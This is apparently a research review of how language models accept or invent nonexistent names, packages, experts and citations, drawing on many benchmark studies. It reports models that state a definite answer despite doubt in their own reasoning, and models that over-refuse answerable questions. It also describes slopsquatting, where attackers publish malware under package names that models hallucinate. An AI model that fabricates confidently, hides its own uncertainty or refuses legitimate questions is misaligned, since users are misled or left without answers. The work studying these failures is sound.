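Models can usually recognize that familiar fictional characters do not exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, asked Qwen3-14B whether various things were "real" or "fictional" and compared the probabilities of the two words. The model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. Models therefore learn something about existence beyond familiarity, at least for famous fiction that many texts describe as fiction.

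Fine-tuning can easily damage that knowledge. The team fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about an AI system with unusual habits. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the model's estimate of the chance that he is real rose to 55%. The average gap between its estimates for real things and for unrelated made-up ones, such as "Orrenhaus Labs", shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The gap was still 70 points when the team trained the base model instead and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. A forecast made for one version of a model may therefore fail after further training on an unrelated subject.

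Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared how familiar fiction and newly invented items affected 21 models' judgments of true statements. They put 100 statements in the prompt, about either fictional things ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or newly invented ones ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then counted how many ordinary true statements the model had accepted before but no longer did. For cities, the median model stopped accepting 27% of true statements after the fictional prompt and 51% after a prompt about newly invented cities.

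Unfamiliar claims thus disturbed the models' judgements more than familiar ones. But the team did not test whether models accept the invented cities as real. They also inferred familiarity mainly from how they had built the items, although the models' token probabilities gave the expected order. A prompt full of nonsense may also have encouraged the answer "neither true nor false", which counted as a withdrawal. When the team retrained probes with the same statements labelled as true, the probes withdrew less than 8% of true statements in every subject.

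The "known" features are only partly comparable to human source monitoring. They respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name and do not record where those facts came from, so they are closer to the bare sense of familiarity that leads people to accept lures. That familiarity is weak evidence that a thing exists if it comes only from the words in the name. Models also report this signal poorly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown thing, the model leaned towards "yes".

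### Do close copies seem more familiar?

If partial familiarity causes models to accept invented names, the "known" signal should grow stronger as an invented name comes closer to real ones. No published study appears to have varied that closeness in steps and measured the signal. A few come near:

- "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, so one extra letter can be enough to prevent recognition. But Ferrando and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and it may not be typical.
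- Galeone and colleagues compared obviously invented names such as "Karvistan" with plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". With their best steering method, the model declined 73% of questions about the first kind and 60% about the second. The difference is small for 30 questions of each kind, and it concerns refusals rather than the strength of the signal.
- *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) had a model rate 3,000 invented names for how much they resembled real ones. It averaged the ratings over each type of question and used them to check another explanation of hallucination rates, so they do not show how models recognise individual names.

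A direct test would start with real names that a model knows well and change a letter, then a word, then the whole name. For each version, researchers would measure the "known" and "unknown" features and record whether the model treats the name as real. They would need to match the names for length and for how often their parts appear in the training data, because common words might raise familiarity even when a name doesn't resemble a particular real one.

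They would also need to separate recognition from guessing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scores models on the correct facts they give about a name. Models scored at most 0.02 on invented people but 0.06 on invented papers. A descriptive title lets a model guess the paper's subject, so it can write something plausible about a paper it does not recognise.

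## How often do models describe invented things when asked?

A model may describe an invented thing as real even when its internal activity clearly marks the name as unfamiliar. In published tests, models have accepted from about 1% to 100% of invented names as real, depending on the model, the kind of name and the wording of the question.

### How PhantomBench works

The largest of these tests is PhantomBench, for which Jung and Gonen recombined real names from 17 categories, including diseases and festivals. Each invented term combines half of a real one with either other real words or words spliced at common prefixes and suffixes. For events, works and places, they joined a common phrase to a rarer one, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any name that appeared in Dolma in any of four capitalisations.

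This left 62,411 names, of which 36,901 are terms and 25,510 are events, works or places. (The paper's text gives 25,890 for the second group, but its table adds up to 25,510, which fits the total.) Medical terms from a single source make up 45% of the list, so Jung and Gonen weight each category equally when they average.

The models answered four kinds of question: whether a thing exists, what it is or means, when it dates from, and where it is or took place. Six open models answered questions about the whole list. Another 15 answered questions about smaller sets, mainly one of 1,060 terms and one of 1,200 other names.

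A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. To check the judge, Jung and Gonen had four people judge 120 replies. For each person, they compared how well that person and the judge agreed with the other three. With a small allowance for its lower cost, the judge did at least as well as each person. This supports using it to detect large differences, but the check doesn't measure its error rate, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little. The judge also judged its own replies when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the model under test.

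### Does the question assume the thing exists?

On average, the six main models accepted 16.2% of the names when asked whether they existed and 33.4% when asked what they meant. Without Gemma 3 12B, the averages fall to 10.2% and 22.8%, so the gap does not depend on that model. The table shows results for some of the models on the smaller sets.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Other names: does it exist? | Other names: where? |
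|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 15.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 17.1% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 18.6% |

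Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected nearly every invented term when asked whether it existed, but explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. For invented events, works and places, it accepted 29.3% when asked whether they existed and 28.6% when asked what they were. Asking first whether something exists would therefore catch nearly all of GPT-OSS's fabrications but far fewer of Gemini's.

Presupposing questions do not always raise the rate. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14.3% of terms when asked whether they existed but only 0.9% when asked for a date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.3% when asked for a date. This is partly because the scoring counts a reply as abstaining if it gives no date, even when the reply takes the term's existence for granted. The words in a term also tend to suggest a meaning but seldom a date. Jung and Gonen found higher rates for questions about a term's etymology,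 uses or related concepts than for questions about dates and places. They suggest that open questions leave room for more answers. Because results vary so much among presupposing questions, a forecaster would need to know exactly what the user asks.

Smaller changes in wording also affect how often models go along with a request. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could properly satisfy, many of them naming packages or features that do not exist. Each request came in one of ten everyday framings. Models went along with 64% of the requests that asked for an example "for our internal docs", compared with 44% of those framed as a quick question and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Rates were in between when the request mentioned a deadline or said a boss had asked for it.

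Each framing used a different set of 21 to 32 requests, so some of this difference may come from the requests themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the 21-point gap runs from 8 to 34 points. The order of the framings stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the kind of request, so framing probably has a real effect.

### Which models accept the most?

On average across all four questions and the full PhantomBench list, Gemma 3 12B accepted 73.3% of the names, Mistral 7B 33.9%, Gemma 2 9B 16.5%, Qwen 3 8B 10.3%, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Gemma 3 12B accepted more than four times as many names as Gemma 2 9B, an older model of similar size from the same developer. Bang and colleagues also found an increase between versions in their test of recombined names, where Llama 3.1 70B accepted 40.7% and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 66.9%.

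Model size doesn't predict acceptance any better. In the Qwen 3 family, acceptance mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, then rose again at 32 billion. When asked where invented events and places were, the 14-billion model accepted 16.1% of them and the 32-billion model accepted 43.1%. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern in Bang and colleagues' test, where the 70-billion version accepted about twice as many names as the 8-billion one and the 405-billion version accepted the fewest.

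The programming requests help explain why size alone does not predict whether a model will describe something invented. Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Models with up to 7 billion weights accepted 84% of these, while models with at least 80 billion accepted 32%. For plausible packages and features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion weights, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

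This fits the distinction that Kalai and Vempala draw between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can work out from general principles that an algorithm is impossible, but no principle shows that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". (Sixteen of the 17 models explained how to use it.)

### Does reasoning help?

The reasoning models in PhantomBench seldom said that an invented thing existed, but when asked what the invented names meant, they accepted more than half of them. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training because they did not test the same models without it.

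*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a broader problem, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from.

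Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and human preferences generally made the models abstain more when they should. The last stage, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, made them abstain less. They suspect that rewarding definite answers teaches models to give them even when no answer is right, which agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing. In some cases, a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

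Few of these questions resemble questions about an invented conference, so the 24% should not be assumed to apply to invented names. Other evidence is mixed. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, went along with the fewest impossible requests of the models Dasu and colleagues tested. It accepted 31% of the invented packages and features, about half the average for large models. On 28 of 361 prompts, it used its full allowance of 16,384 tokens without answering.

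Unfinished replies also complicate PhantomBench's results. GPT-OSS accepted fewer invented names at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. When asked where a term came from, for example, it accepted 43.9% at medium and 72.7% at low. But at medium it finished only 24.5% of its replies to those questions, and Jung and Gonen count only finished replies. The questions it finished may simply have been the ones on which it was more likely to abstain.

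### Does specialist training help?

Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with general models on invented terms from the specialists' fields. One might expect a model trained on medical text to reject invented medical terms more often than a general model, because it has seen more real ones.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
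| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

Only MedGemma improved on its general counterpart. Three pairs are too few to establish why, but they show that more knowledge of a field doesn't always make a model better at spotting false terms in it. Specialist training also changes how a model answers, and a model trained to explain thousands of legal terms may have learned to explain any term it is given.

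### Recognition or general caution?

A model could reject every invented name by declining to answer anything, so Jung and Gonen also tested real names that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more on the invented names than on the real ones. The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on real names, so part of their good result comes from a general reluctance to answer.

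Bang and colleagues measured both tendencies in 13 models. They counted how often each model declined to answer questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They also tested the models on 8,000 names made by recombining the names of real species and medicines, such as the "animal Penapis lusitanica", and on 1,950 businesses, events and products that language models had invented. The table shows six of the 13 models.

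| Model | Declined answerable questions | Accepted recombined names | Accepted names invented by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 90.9% | 76.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined five out of six questions that it should have been able to answer. Any comparison of acceptance rates therefore needs a score that corrects for general caution. Caution does not explain every difference between models, however. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet declined the same share of answerable questions, yet Claude accepted five times as many recombined names. Bang and colleagues add that Claude models often expressed uncertainty in these replies, even while treating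 a species as real.

Rare real names make a harder comparison than common ones. Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it had no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real names and at 0.322 with those for common ones, so abstention on rare names accounts for about 57% of the variation in abstention on invented names, and abstention on common names for about 10%. The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented names. With common names, they more often assumed the thing existed and only declined to give the detail.

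Brzezinka's probes were much worse at separating invented athletes from obscure real ones than from famous ones. This suggests that models can detect fairly well whether a name is familiar, but are worse at detecting whether it is real. Training a model to reject more invented names may therefore also make it reject more real names that few people have written about.

Jung and Gonen conclude that tests can use invented names in place of rare real ones, which would avoid the slow work of checking answers about rare things. Their conclusion holds for how often a model abstains but not for how often it is wrong, since an answer about a rare disease may be correct and an answer about an invented one cannot be. The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent results would.

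### Does a more plausible name raise acceptance?

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, designed a test of whether more plausible names attract more errors. They invented 200 names for bacteria in four sets of 50:

- two English words, such as "Crimson Horizon"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
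- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

Researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each invented entity as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let the model say it had no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their replies, and the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a partial error, the range is about 0.5% to 92%.

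These headline figures combine the four sets, so they show how much models differ but not whether better-formed names attract more errors. Comparing the sets would not settle this alone, because they differ in more than plausibility. Models can provide a good deal of accurate information about *Escherichia*, so claiming limited knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" is less of an error than claiming it of "Crimson Horizon". Rating one's knowledge of the bacterium is also a different task from describing it.

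Bang and colleagues' two kinds of name allow a second, indirect comparison. All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the names invented by language models, usually by a wide margin. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the model-invented ones. Recombined names contain pieces of real ones, so their similarity to real names could explain the difference. The type of entity could also explain it, because the recombined names were all species and medicines, while the others were businesses, events and products. There are so many beetles that people have little reason to doubt that one they have never heard of exists, and models may have learned to treat unfamiliar species the same way from their training text.

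They also looked at whether the place in a question matters, sorting cities and countries by how often books mention them. They report that acceptance was lowest for places with a moderate number of mentions, but then explain why models would fabricate most about those places, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

The programming requests suggest that acceptance may not keep rising as a name gets closer to a real one. Dasu and colleagues included misspelled names of real packages, which are closer to real names than the invented names are. Models accepted only 14% of these, compared with 94% of the well-spelled inventions for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. A model can correct a misspelling to the name the user meant, but an invented name such as "express-fastrouter" follows the naming habits of real packages without being a version of any particular one. Acceptance may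 then be highest for names that resemble many real ones but aren't a near copy of any.

### Invented details in medical questions

In the tests so far, the invented thing is usually the subject of the question. In practice it may be one detail among many true ones, such as a test result copied wrongly into a patient's notes. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 clinical cases that each contained one invented test, sign or condition. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

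Six models elaborated on invented details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice does not explain the errors. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the prompt's warning as a single line.

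Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a list of situations in which to abstain. The models then abstained more on unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly. This is some evidence that a warning doesn't work just by making a model doubt everything, including real tests.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 20 were about an invented thing and 25 mentioned one in an otherwise realistic clinical question. They counted mainly long, unhedged replies about an invented protocol or concept as serious errors, because a clinician might act on these. The models made serious errors at similar rates in both cases, in 29.0% of replies about an invented thing and 24.8% of replies to questions that only mentioned one.

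Claude Opus 4.5 used at least one hedging phrase in 42.2% of its replies to these 45 questions, compared with 8.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched for the phrases, so it may have missed some replies that flatly said the thing doesn't exist.

### Do different models accept the same names?

Shared associations should lead different models to accept the same invented names. Allaf and Ozcan measured how alike the five models' results were on each question, on a scale from 0 (no more alike than results on different questions) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.83 for serious errors and 0.07 for errors of any kind, most of which were citations that nobody could verify. The 0.83 is partly due to the scoring rules, under which few questions without an invented thing could produce a serious error.

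Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models the same 270 requests and found that knowing the request helped more in predicting errors than knowing the model. The request explained 34% of the variation in results, while the model explained 15%. At least 16 models complied with each of 33 requests, and no model complied with another ten.

Much of this agreement comes from the kind of request, and less comes from the individual name. Models accepted 94% of invented npm packages, 87% of invented Rust packages, 63% of invented Python modules and 33% of invented Java features. At the higher rates, models will often agree by chance. If each model had accepted each npm package with an independent probability of 94%, at least 16 of the 17 models would have accepted about nine of the 12 packages. The actual number was ten. For the ten Rust packages, the same calculation gives about three, but the actual number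 was six. This hints that some names attract errors from nearly every model, though 22 names are too few to establish that.

### Newer models and web search

Most of the models behind these rates are out of date. The newest Claude model in these tests is Opus 4.5, the newest Gemini model is 2.5 Pro, and the OpenAI models are GPT-4o and the open GPT-OSS models. Dasu and colleagues included open models released in 2026, and the five largest models they tested still accepted 85% of the invented npm and Rust packages on average. The best of the five, MiniMax-M3, accepted half.

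Newer models may do better or worse. Acceptance of invented entities does not always fall with each release, since it rose sharply between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

Many people now use models that can search the web for a record of the thing they are asked about. Jung and Gonen did not measure how much more often search leads chatbots to abstain, and Allaf and Ozcan gave their models no search tools.

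Jung and Gonen point out that search may help less in languages other than English, where it can miss things that exist and lead the model to reject them. Searches can also return pages that mention invented names, such as the news reports that have now published "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign". The model then has to read those pages closely enough to recognize that the term is made up. Attackers can also publish harmful software under an invented package name that models tend to accept, and a search would then find a real package.

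Looking up package names in a registry does not catch every fabrication, either. In 18% of the errors that Dasu and colleagues recorded for invented packages and features, the code used only real components, and the false claim was in a comment, a function name or the explanation.

Researchers could measure the effect of search by asking the same models about the same invented names with and without it. They could also include rare real names to see how many the models wrongly reject.

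## Which false names do models produce unprompted?

When the user supplies no name, a forecaster has no list of candidates to start from. The forecaster can predict the exact name only if the same request keeps producing the same names, whether from one model or from several. Some invented software packages and experts recur often, but invented papers rarely do.

"Unprompted" here means that the user doesn't supply the name, although the request usually calls for one. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. Without the request, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation.

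### Packages that nobody has published

Most code relies on packages from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from install commands in the code and asked each model which packages its code and the original task would need. Of the 2.23 million names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 21.7% for open models.

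There were 205,474 different false names, and each came up only about twice on average. But when Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the false names came back on every run and 39% never came back.

This sample favours names that recur, because a name that a prompt nearly always produces is more likely to turn up in it. The 43% therefore describes the false names a user would typically meet, not all the false names a model could write. For the names users typically meet, earlier runs can predict later ones, much as one group's errors on a DRM list predict the next group's.

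When the team stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens, the share of false names rose slightly. In many cases, then, a false name must have been among the most probable continuations rather than just an unlucky draw.

Repetition also creates a security risk that researchers call *slopsquatting*. An attacker asks a model for code, notes which false package names recur, and publishes harmful software under one of them. Anyone who later installs that package because a model suggested it runs the attacker's code, even if they first check that the package exists.

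### Newer models and a counting problem

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave were false, about the same rate as for GPT models two years earlier. DeepSeek's open model did no worse than the others, but small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), almost half of the 100,896 package names given by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters were false.

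Churilov's rates come from a revision in November 2026 that lowered every model's figure by about a fifth. The largest correction was for packages installed under one name and imported under another. For example, programmers install "Pillow" but write "import PIL". Earlier versions of the study had counted some such correct lines as errors.

The same problem probably affects a finding in Raj and Sahu's *Names Can Hurt* (2026). They gave 300 coding requests to Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama 3.3 70B for the ones it kept failing. Their detector flagged 179 package names as hallucinated, but half of these were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that checking the registry would miss half the danger. However, the detector flagged existing packages for signs such as few maintainers, and "pil" alone accounted for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages. Many of those flags may have been on correct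 code.

Raj and Sahu also report that the larger model failed on about 84% of the requests it took over. The two Llama models therefore often fail on the same requests, but this doesn't show that they write the same false names.

### Do different models invent the same packages?

In the tests by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct false names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This percentage gives a name that appeared once the same weight as a name that appeared a hundred times, so it may understate the scope for forecasts that apply to several models.

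All five models in Churilov's study produced the same 104 false names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names, but they made up 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, or 42%. They averaged 26 mentions each, while the other names averaged fewer than two. Some of this difference is expected, because names that come up often have more chances to appear in every model's output. Even so, a forecaster could cover a large share of the errors with a short list of names.

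To compare models in pairs, Churilov used *Jaccard similarity*:

similarity = names that both models produced ÷ names that either model produced

The average overlap between two models was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, sharing 344 of 1,005 names (0.342). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of only 0.176, although they come from the same developer. Each model answered each prompt once, so some names may look specific to one model only because the others were not run again.

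Deese's lists were similarly uneven. Some led many people to recall the same false word, while others led almost nobody to do so. The 104 shared names are the closest counterpart to a strong lure such as "sleep". Psychologists can estimate a lure's strength beforehand from free association, but Churilov and Spracklen et al. identified recurring names only after the models had written them.

### How close are false packages to real ones?

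Spracklen and colleagues measured closeness by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Only 13.4% of the false Python names were within two changes of a real package. Another 37.9% were three to five changes away, and 48.6% were at least six away. Most of the false names are therefore not misspellings, and a forecaster who changed only one or two characters in real names would miss them.

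The false names that all five of Churilov's models produced may be closer to real names than other false names are. Of these 104 names, 54 were a single change away from a registered package, and those 54 made up 58% of the mentions. But PyPI and npm together hold about five million names, so many plausible short strings will be one letter away from a registered name. A fair test would compare the shared names with names of similar length that only one model produced.

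A false name can also be close to a real one in ways that spelling doesn't capture. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the false Python names were real JavaScript packages. These errors resemble failures of source monitoring, since the model gives a real name but assigns it to the wrong language. Only 0.17% of the false names were packages that had been on PyPI and later disappeared.

### Experts who never lived

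Models also tend to reuse certain names for people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert and 30 asking for two. The answers show which names a model is most likely to give an invented person, though they don't count as fabrications because the prompts asked for fiction.

| Model | Usual expert | Share of one-expert prompts | Usual partner | Both names in two-expert prompts |
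|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Elena Vasquez | 66% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Elena Vasquez | 30% | Marcus Chen | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Elena Vasquez | 6% | Marcus Chen | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT (highest rate of any version) | Elara Voss | 23% | none | – |

The prompts covered subjects from marine biology to ancient Rome, so the subject evidently had little effect on the name Gemini produced. The invented person's role can matter, though. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer "Marcus Chen" in all 100 tries, but the same model never used that name in their own 30 prompts that asked for one expert.

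They also argue that the names come in pairs. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in about 26 of 270 replies from the nine Claude versions they tested, compared with about 13 expected if each name appeared independently at its usual rate for each version. So the pairing is real but weaker than the phrase "ghost couple" suggests, at least for Claude.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline in later Claude versions to deliberate suppression by the developer. Their evidence is the decline itself, which new training data could also have caused. The decline wasn't steady either, since Claude Opus 4.5 used "Elena Vasquez" as often as Claude Opus 4 had. Whatever the cause, a list of the names models use most soon goes out of date.

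Brzozowski and Chung also found these names presented as real people on website staff pages and in the bylines of papers. Real people called Elena Vasquez exist, but the pair found none with the jobs and employers described. On Zenodo, a public archive for research, they found 1,655 records of papers supposedly published in two journals that do not exist. Most of the records listed dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of them were registered in March or April 2026.

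The 1,655 records come from one apparently automated operation, so their number doesn't show how often a favourite name recurs. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, but only 77 of the records list her. Brzozowski and Chung think her rank is meaningful because they searched for the journals rather than for her. However, they had found those journals by looking up papers under the favourite names, so the search was already biased towards such names.

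### False references in published papers

Most invented references vanish when a user checks them, but some reach print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv, bioRxiv, the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) and PubMed Central. They looked for titles that do not exist, in four steps:

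1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic references and to extract unclear titles again. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

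Subtracting the earlier rate matters because most unmatched references have ordinary causes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references that a checking tool had flagged in survey papers about AI. It found that 78.5% were real papers whose details had been garbled by text-extraction software, and only 5.1% were entirely invented. If such faults are equally common every year, the subtraction removes them.

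The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references entered the four collections in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the estimate depends on the trend having continued to the end of the year.

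They call the estimate conservative because they checked only titles, so they missed references that combine a real title with false details. The estimate could be too high if something else made references harder to match after 2022. Language models are still the most likely cause, because arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44).

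Smaller studies that identified individual false references had similar results. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one false reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the latest conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the count at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

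### Who gets credit for papers that don't exist?

Zhao and colleagues also tried to link the authors in arXiv's references to real researchers. Authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone, so some of the names were probably invented too. The authors who matched were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in real references from the same field and month. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

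An invented name can match a real researcher by chance, especially if the name is common. To limit this, the team accepted a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work. They also found that the real references in papers with hallucinated ones were skewed towards prominent authors. This skew therefore seems to come from how models choose references in general.

Well-known researchers appear often in training text about their subjects, so a model asked about one of those subjects should be likely to produce their names. One false reference in *Testing Our Foundations*, for example, credits a paper to four prominent scholars in computing education who did not write it and published nothing together that year. A forecaster might therefore predict a false reference's authors more accurately than its title.

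Whole false references seldom recur. About 42% of the references in Naser's study did not match a real paper. But when a model gave the same reference in at least two of three runs, it was real 88.9% of the time, and when at least three models gave the same one, it was real 95.6% of the time. So the false references must have varied much more than the real ones.

Length is one likely reason that false references recur less often than false package names. If a model has an 80% chance of repeating each word of a title, it has an 11% chance of repeating all ten words (0.8¹⁰), but it would repeat a one-word package name 80% of the time. The names and phrases inside false references may recur even when the complete references do not, but Naser matched whole works and so would not have detected this.

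### Do models agree about things they make up?

Models may also agree on the details of an invented thing. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13 models from four families. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept in a subject such as physics or law, and marked one of four options as correct. Another model then answered without seeing the mark. The answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, excluding questions they declined to answer, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

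When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the score rose to 86%, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. Models did somewhat better on direct questions written by models in their own family, but they also did well on those from other families.

Clues in the wording explain some of this. For questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. Three of the researchers tried 340 of the questions and scored much lower than the models, so the models must also have used clues that people miss. Older models such as GPT-2 did little better than chance, while recent base models did as well as their assistant versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes from pretraining data.

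The experiment shows that models find the same invented answers plausible when given the options, but not that two models would invent the same concept or name themselves. The models may also have been able to answer some questions from real knowledge, such as one asking which of four chemical elements is most likely to form a compound with a noble gas through "quantum tunneling".

No one appears to have repeated the test on newer models. The closest recent evidence is about real subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

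Other studies differ on whether more accurate models share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if both are generally accurate. But *HalluScore* (2026) reports that GPT-5 shared fewer errors with other models, often under 35%, while pairs from the same family shared about 62% to 67%. Both results can hold because *HalluScore* counts whether models fail on the same questions, so a model that seldom fails has fewer failures to share, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looks only at questions that both models got wrong.

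### Default names and errors of recall

Recurring false names can arise in two ways. A *default name* appears when a request needs a name but gives little reason to prefer any particular one. An *error of recall* occurs when a request calls for a real item and the model writes something associated with it instead. Only errors of recall closely resemble the false memories in the DRM procedure.

A default name should turn up across unrelated subjects and change from one model family or version to another. The fictional experts fit this description. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a cruder case. Of the 100 fabricated references it classified from papers at a leading AI conference, two contained unfilled template placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

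An error of recall should be confined to one subject and appear in models from different developers, because it depends on real items that were in all of their training data. Many of the shared package names seem to be such errors. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its parts, and that models then treat this as the name to install. For instance, four of the 104 names belong to parts of the JavaScript framework Ember that cannot be installed separately.

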